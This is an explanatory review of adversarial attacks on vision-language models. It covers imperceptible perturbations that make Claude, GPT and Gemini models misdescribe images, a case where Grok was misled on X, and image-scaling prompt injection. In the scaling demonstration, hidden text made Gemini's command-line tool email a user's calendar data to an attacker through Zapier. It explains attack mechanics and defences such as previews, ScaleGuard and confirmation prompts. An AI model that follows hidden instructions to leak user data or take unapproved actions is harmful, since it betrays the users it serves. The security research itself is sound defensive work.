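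The success rate depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the threshold. FRA-Attack's average success rate on three closed models was 4.0% at ε = 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With one CLIP model as the surrogate instead of three, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Using three surrogates presumably helps because a pattern that works on all of them depends less on the quirks of any one. Asking the models to reason before answering changed the rates by less than 3 percentage points, which is consistent with the error happening before the reasoning starts.

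Which model was most vulnerable depended on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most vulnerable closed model in Yuan and colleagues' tests but the least vulnerable in the ETH test of historical photographs. Models had to describe an image in one test and judge its authenticity in the other. The ETH researchers also picked their sources and targets by hand, while Yuan and colleagues paired theirs at random.

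In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their method outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. They list GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the commercial models now in wide use. An attack can outperform earlier ones and still rarely produce a description that closely matches the target. FRA-Attack, for example, beat M-Attack on every closed model but rarely passed the 0.9 threshold.

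### Files, uploads and screenshots

Most of these success rates are for images uploaded directly to the models. Yuan and colleagues queried the commercial models through the vendors' APIs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind WebInject, also used official APIs in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* to test GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7, among others. The source pictures in the M-Attack and FRA-Attack tests were 224 pixels square, far smaller than most photos people post. A Claude model with 28-pixel patches would divide such a picture into only 64 patches and would not need to shrink it.

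Some of the ETH examples involved a real platform, X. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* calls the assistant on X "Grok", without a version number, to distinguish it from Grok 4.2. By that convention, the false death rumour, the mushroom and several other examples went through X. The researchers don't say whether X resized, compressed or otherwise changed the files, or whether Grok received the original upload. They also give no success rate for images posted on X, so the examples show that an image can mislead Grok there but not how often.

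In the shopping test with OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, the researchers took a screenshot of Amazon search results and replaced one product picture with a perturbed one. Atlas recommended that product. The researchers did not upload the picture to Amazon, so, as with the perturbed thumbnails in the WebMirage tests, it never passed through the shop's own image processing.

The ETH researchers write that a screenshot of any perturbed image in their paper is enough to mislead reverse image search, but they give no rates, and their claim is about a search engine, not a VLM. None of these studies reports photographing a perturbed image with a phone, so the best evidence on phone photographs is still the tests on older models.

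### Cropping, blur and compression

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of three changes that a platform or user might make to an image, all simulated in software. The table gives FRA-Attack's success rates at the 0.5 threshold on 100 pairs. The first row comes from a separate test of the same attack, apparently on the same pairs.

| Processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
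| None | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| Crop to the central 90%, enlarge | 83% | 59% | 63% |
| Slight blur | 29% | 3% | 22% |

With 100 pairs, differences of about 5 points could easily be chance, so JPEG compression had no measurable effect. Cropping didn't weaken the attack either, which is less surprising because the search uses random crops. The higher rates after cropping may be partly chance, but cropping may also remove the edges, where repeated random crops build up less of the target.

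The blur looks mild but removes a lot of fine detail. Each new pixel takes about 79% of its value from the old pixel and 11% from each neighbour, first across the picture and then down it. In a one-pixel checkerboard, all four direct neighbours have the opposite sign, so the pattern keeps

$$(0.787 - 2 \times 0.107)^2 \approx 0.33$$

of its strength. A change of 16 units shrinks to about 5. A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide keeps about 62%, or 10 units. FRA-Attack's average under blur was 18%, between its averages at budgets of 4 and 8 without blur. That is roughly what one would expect if much of the attack lies in detail one or two pixels wide.

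The tests lacked a baseline of unperturbed pictures put through the same processing. This matters less for a targeted attack than it did for the celebrity test, since an ordinary photo would almost never match an unrelated target. But without that baseline, readers can't tell how much each defence harms normal use. The WebMirage tests did include this comparison, and JPEG compression at the same quality made the agents fail about a tenth of their ordinary tasks. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from agents making more mistakes in general.

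JPEG did more damage to WebMirage than to FRA-Attack, while slight blur did less. The two attacks differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but FRA-Attack's search does favour coarser patterns. At each step, it splits the gradient into coarse and fine waves and multiplies each by

$$(1-d)^{1.5}$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for a uniform change to 1 for the finest pattern. A wave halfway along that scale keeps only 35% of its weight. Yuan and colleagues added this filter because fine detail in the gradient tends to reflect one particular surrogate.

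Other recent attacks include steps designed mainly to improve transfer that might also help with recapture. Wang and colleagues start with a target shrunk to 56 pixels and add finer detail in two later stages. Jia and colleagues vary exposure and white balance during the search, two of the changes a camera introduces. But in 2016, changes in brightness and contrast did far less damage to attacks than blur did, so an attack that is robust only to lighting changes may not survive being photographed by a phone.

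### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

An attacker may be able to change a model's answer without being able to choose the new one. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *VisInject*. They perturbed pictures, with a budget of 16/255, to try to make four small open VLMs mention a chosen phrase, such as a web address or an advertisement, when users asked ordinary questions about a picture. They then compared 6,615 pairs of responses to clean and perturbed versions of seven pictures.

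In an automatic comparison of the wording, 66.4% of the pairs differed substantially. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase. Of these, 31 contained only a fragment of the theme, 17 contained something similar in kind, such as "account number" for "card number", and 2 contained the phrase itself or something close to it. Both of those came from a screenshot of computer code, where a web address would look normal.

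The 66.4% figure is an average over models that behaved in opposite ways. Three of them changed their answers almost every time, and the fourth, BLIP-2, never did:

$$\frac{2205(100\%) + 735(100\%) + 1470(98.6\%) + 2205(0\%)}{6615} \approx 66.4\%$$

This also explains a trend that Liu and Lao attribute to using more surrogates. The share of disturbed answers rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. The surrogates were also the models under test, so BLIP-2's share of the pairs fell from a half to a third to a quarter, which accounts for the whole rise.

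BLIP-2's perfect score is odd, because printed patches and coloured light misled it in other studies. Liu and Lao suggest that the model's resizing and its narrow connection to the language model filter out the perturbation, or that their method produces noise unsuited to attacking BLIP-2. BLIP-2's answers in this set-up may also have depended very little on the picture.

The sweep included no pictures with random noise of the same size, so some of the disturbance might have happened without an attack. Different wording doesn't always mean a different answer, and a language model that judged the same pairs found a substantial change in 46.6% of them.

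The low rate of control is partly due to the method. Liu and Lao first computed an image that pushed the surrogates toward the phrase, then used a separate network to turn it into noise for an ordinary photo. That network works from CLIP's summary of the image, which keeps the general topic but tends to lose exact words. An attack computed directly on the target model can do much better, as the wallpaper patches did, though they failed on an unseen version of Llama.

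*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same difficulty with jailbreaks. The ETH researchers cite it among other papers when they write that image jailbreaks and prompt injections transfer unreliably, while attacks that make a model misrecognise a picture transfer consistently.

One plausible reason is that a jailbreak depends on how a particular language model responds to the altered vectors, which varies with its training. A misrecognition attack succeeds once the encoder's output resembles that of another picture, because the language model then describes that other picture as it normally would. This would explain why FRA-Attack can change what Claude describes in most cases, while no comparable result exists for making closed models follow instructions hidden in a perturbation.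 A high success rate in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Whether attackers need perturbations

Critics have long argued that effort spent on making changes to an image invisible is wasted, because real attackers have simpler means. An attacker can put a sticker on a sign to make a camera misread it, or show a classifier an unusual picture to confuse it. The ETH researchers cite 2021 talks by Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr and a 2019 essay by Catherine Olsson for this objection. Tramèr is one of the four ETH researchers.

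They reply that people now look at the same picture as the model and trust its answer. A visible change would give users a reason to doubt that answer. With an imperceptible perturbation, users see a picture they recognise and a confident statement about it, with no sign that the model is responding to something else.

Perturbing a photo on social media has an advantage over faking a chatbot's answer about it. A forger could post a fake screenshot of Grok calling the photo false without computing a perturbation, but anyone who asked Grok about the original photo would expose the forgery. If the photo itself carries a working perturbation, each reader who checks may get the same false answer. The ETH researchers add that web search may not correct the error, since their perturbed portraits also misled reverse image search.

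The case for perturbing images is weaker in shopping, because a dishonest seller can instead use a more flattering photo or a false description, which might also fool people. The researchers respond that a perturbed photo looks like a routine upload, so a platform would find it hard to prove fraud afterwards. This only helps the seller if nobody examines the file closely, and the researchers concede that even perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 can be visible in high-resolution images.

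The model's answer can also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone looking at the photo. On social media, the attacker may write the question, and asking for a one-sentence answer can remove such clues. The researchers therefore suggest that assistants explain what they see. They reported their findings to xAI in February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but had received no response when they published.

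## Hidden instructions that appear when an image is resized

Some attacks depend on the image being shrunk, even though shrinking removes much of a fine perturbation. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits presented pictures that look harmless at the full size the user sees but contain readable instructions once an AI system shrinks them for the model.

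The technique is older than VLMs. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described a "downscaling attack" on deep-learning applications, and researchers then used it to make classifiers label a picture of a cat as a dog, for example. With VLMs, the attack can do more than cause a wrong label, because a VLM can read hidden text and act on it.

### One pixel in sixteen

When software shrinks a 2048×2048 image to 512×512 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, it keeps one pixel from every 4×4 block and discards the other fifteen. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels can therefore control the whole small image while leaving about 94% of the original's pixels unchanged.

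Take a dark area in which every pixel has a brightness of 20 out of 255. The attacker wants dark letters on a light background in the small image. Where the background should be, the attacker raises the pixel that the software will keep to 200. Where the letters should be, nothing changes. The small image then has letters at 20 on a background at 200, which any model can read. In the large image, the average brightness of a background block is only

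$$\frac{15 \times 20 + 200}{16} \approx 31$$

To the eye, the scattered bright pixels blend in and the area looks almost uniformly dark.

This effect is called aliasing. When samples are too far apart to record a pattern, they produce a different one. The bright pixels in the example repeat every four pixels, and the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem requires at least two samples per repeat, or one every two pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing takes only one every four, and each sample lands on a bright pixel, so the row appears solid white. If the sampling grid moved sideways by one pixel, every sample would land on a dark pixel and the text would disappear.

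Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, express the attacker's task as

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \eta$$

Here $S$ is the picture people see, $\Delta$ is the change to it, $T$ is the small picture the attacker wants, and $\eta$ is the largest error allowed in any pixel of the small picture. Resizing is a weighted sum of pixels with fixed weights, so the attacker can calculate the changes directly, without using a VLM or its gradients. The formula sets no perturbation budget for individual pixels, and some pixels in the example above change by 180 units.

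### Why the attacker has to know the resizing method

Other methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Bilinear resizing typically blends up to 2×2 neighbouring pixels. Bicubic resizing typically uses 4×4 and gives the central ones much more weight. Area averaging gives every pixel in the block the same weight. If a system used area averaging on the example image, the background would be 31 instead of 200, barely lighter than the letters. The attacker could raise all sixteen pixels in each block, but then people could read the text in the large picture too.

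Quiring and colleagues show that at most $(\sigma/\beta)^2$ of the original image's pixels can affect the small image, as a share of the total, where $\beta$ is the reduction factor and $\sigma$ is the width, in pixels, of the area from which each new pixel is computed. They examined three widely used image libraries. The table gives this limit for two reduction factors, capped at 100%.

| Method and library | Width | Reduced 4 times | Reduced 8 times |
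|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three | 1 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Bilinear and bicubic, Pillow | grows with the reduction | 100% | 100% |
| Area averaging, all three | grows with the reduction | 100% | 100% |

A larger original image therefore makes the attack easier to hide. In a test with 36 people, most participants missed the hidden picture when the reduction factor was above five and the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow. They always spotted it when the attack targeted Pillow's bilinear or bicubic method, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

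A resizing method that uses every pixel can still be vulnerable if it gives some pixels more weight than others. To attack OpenCV's bicubic method, Trail of Bits chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels with the most weight. When the image shrank, the dark background turned red and the hidden text stayed black.

The attacker needs to know both the resizing method and the library, because libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits sent each system test images containing checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which resizing methods distort in different ways. This usually revealed both the method and the library. Hiding these details offers limited protection, since there are few options to try. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful attacks on image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu and others that did not disclose their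 resizing settings. Sometimes the attacker can also influence the method by choosing the image's size. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively fall back to nearest neighbour when the reduction factor is an odd whole number.

### The systems affected and the calendar data

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on six ways of using AI models:

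- Gemini's command-line tool, which developers run in a terminal
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent service

Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the hidden instructions worked in these demonstrations. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one, so a user who checked the screen would not have seen the hidden instruction. The test of Google Assistant ran on a phone, but Trail of Bits doesn't describe photographing an attack image with the phone's camera.

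The most serious demonstration used Gemini's command-line tool with Zapier, a service that lets software act in other apps. When a user gave the tool an image, the model read the hidden text, fetched the user's Google Calendar data through Zapier and emailed it to the attacker.

The hidden text got an instruction to the model without the user seeing it, and the model followed it. The email went out without the user's permission because Zapier's default configuration set the command-line tool to trust every request to use Zapier. With confirmation switched on, the user would have seen a request to send calendar data to a stranger and could have refused it. With automatic approval, the attacker may not have needed hidden text, because ordinary text in a document or picture that the user hadn't read closely could have had the same result if the model followed it.

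### Through a screenshot or a camera

No published study appears to have tested one of these images after it was screenshotted or photographed with a phone. Based on the arithmetic, most would probably fail.

A 2048×2048 picture doesn't fit on a 1920×1080 screen, so a webpage will usually shrink it before the user takes a screenshot. If the browser happened to shrink it with the method the attack was designed for, the hidden text would appear on the screen, where the user could see it too.

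A smaller picture could fit on the page unchanged, but the text would appear only if the agent's software shrank the screenshot enough. Screenshots for standard-tier Claude models are shrunk by a factor of about 1.3, at which even nearest neighbour keeps more than half of the pixels. An example in *Adversarial Preprocessing* at the same factor shows a visible mixture of the two pictures. Newer models that accept the screenshot at full size don't shrink it, so the text stays hidden. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks it by a factor of 5.7, but the attacker would need to know where on the screen the picture will be. In the 4×4 example, only one of the sixteen possible alignments between the picture and the sampling grid reveals the text.

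The attack works less well through a camera. By the sampling theorem, the camera needs at least two pixels for each pixel across the picture, so a picture 2,048 pixels wide would need 4,096, more than the full width of a 4,000-pixel photograph. With fewer, the lens and sensor blend neighbouring pixels, much as area averaging does. A faint trace of the text could remain, like the difference between 31 and 20 in the example, and a model might sometimes read it, but a person looking at the picture would have a similar chance of doing so.

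In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) altered the raw data from a camera's sensor so that the camera's own processing would turn it into a working attack image. They report high success rates against classifiers, even when they had to imitate the processing with a neural network. Such a pattern may therefore survive a phone's processing if the attacker plans for it. However, they edited the data after it left the sensor, so they didn't test how the lens, distance or angle would affect the attack.

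### Text hidden in texture

Another way of hiding text depends much less on exact pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to draw busy scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, whose broad light and dark areas follow the shapes of letters. At full size, the texture distracts from the letters, but shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the letters.

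They made 300 such images at 512×512 pixels and asked four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash) to describe each one and report any text. An attack succeeded if the model's description revealed the instruction when the image was small but not when it was full-size.

| Width and height after shrinking | Reduction factor | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8 | 58.8% |
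| 128 pixels | 4 | 17.7% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.9% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.6% |

The attack works mainly at image sizes far below those current models accept. A webpage might display a picture as a 64-pixel thumbnail, but the user would then see the small version too. Similarly, a photograph taken from far enough away to blur the texture might reveal the letters to the model, but also to anyone standing beside the camera.

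The closest measured result for a webpage comes from the same images. Zhao and colleagues placed each one on a page with harmless buttons and others that the attacker controlled, then let a web agent navigate the page. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.7% of runs and took a relevant harmful action in 4.0%. For GPT-4o, the rates were 30.3% and 3.7%, so both agents usually noticed the instruction without acting on it. With the comparison images, Gemini took harmful actions in 2.3% of runs and GPT-4o in 1.7%. Over 300 images, that is 12 runs against 7 for Gemini and 11 against 5 for GPT-4o, differences small enough to be chance. The comparison images apparently contained hidden text too, since Gemini reported an instruction in 37.3% of them.

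### Later evidence on Gemini

Trail of Bits' account includes no response from Google, Zapier or Genspark. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), again lists Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark and doesn't mention a fix.

The attack in *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), unrelated to the webpage attack of the same name, starts with random noise and adjusts it according to the model's replies. The abstract reports an 84.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results give 87% for one search method and 91% for the other. The test used 20 images, and its count of successes matches its count of all "unintended classifications or responses", so it may include ordinary errors caused by noise. The paper also reports an average of about 12 calls to the model per trial but 23 rounds of search per success,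 although each round needs a reply. These results are too unreliable to show whether Gemini remained vulnerable to hidden text.

### Limits, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. This prevents the attack only if no other software shrinks the image first. For example, a developer's application has to shrink oversized screenshots before sending them to Claude.

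If a system must shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends that it show users exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. A preview would have exposed the text in the calendar demonstration, whatever resizing method the system used. But a preview helps only if someone looks at it, so it suits a person uploading one photo much better than an agent taking hundreds of screenshots unsupervised.

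Researchers disagree about how far a safer resizing method would help. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues recommended area averaging, along with a filter that rebuilds the pixels used in resizing from their neighbours. To defeat the filter, an attacker would have to change about half of the pixels in each neighbourhood, which people would notice. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most such defences fail when the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the model they protect. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of resizing method. Area averaging also barely helped against text hidden in texture. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with area averaging and 68% without a defence. JPEG compression and slight blur were no better. These steps barely affect the letters because they are broad shapes.

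Software can also look for the attack in an image's frequency spectrum, its breakdown into coarse and fine waves, where pixels changed at regular intervals leave regular peaks. Quiring, Müller and Rieck used these peaks to detect every attack that replaced the whole small image and 90% of those that changed only part of it. An attacker who knew about this check could evade it, but a second check that compared pixels directly was harder to evade.

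To defend against text in texture, Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently only in the smaller versions. ScaleGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images. After the attacker adapted once, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images. It rejected none of 70 clean images, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 4%. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the scoring. When a stricter judge required an exact match, the rate without ScaleGuard was 15.7% instead of 61.4%.

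Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This works however the text reached the model, so it also covers visible instructions and methods of hiding text that nobody has found yet. However, the user must be able to recognise a harmful request. In the calendar case, the confirmation prompt would have to show what data the tool was about to send and to whom.
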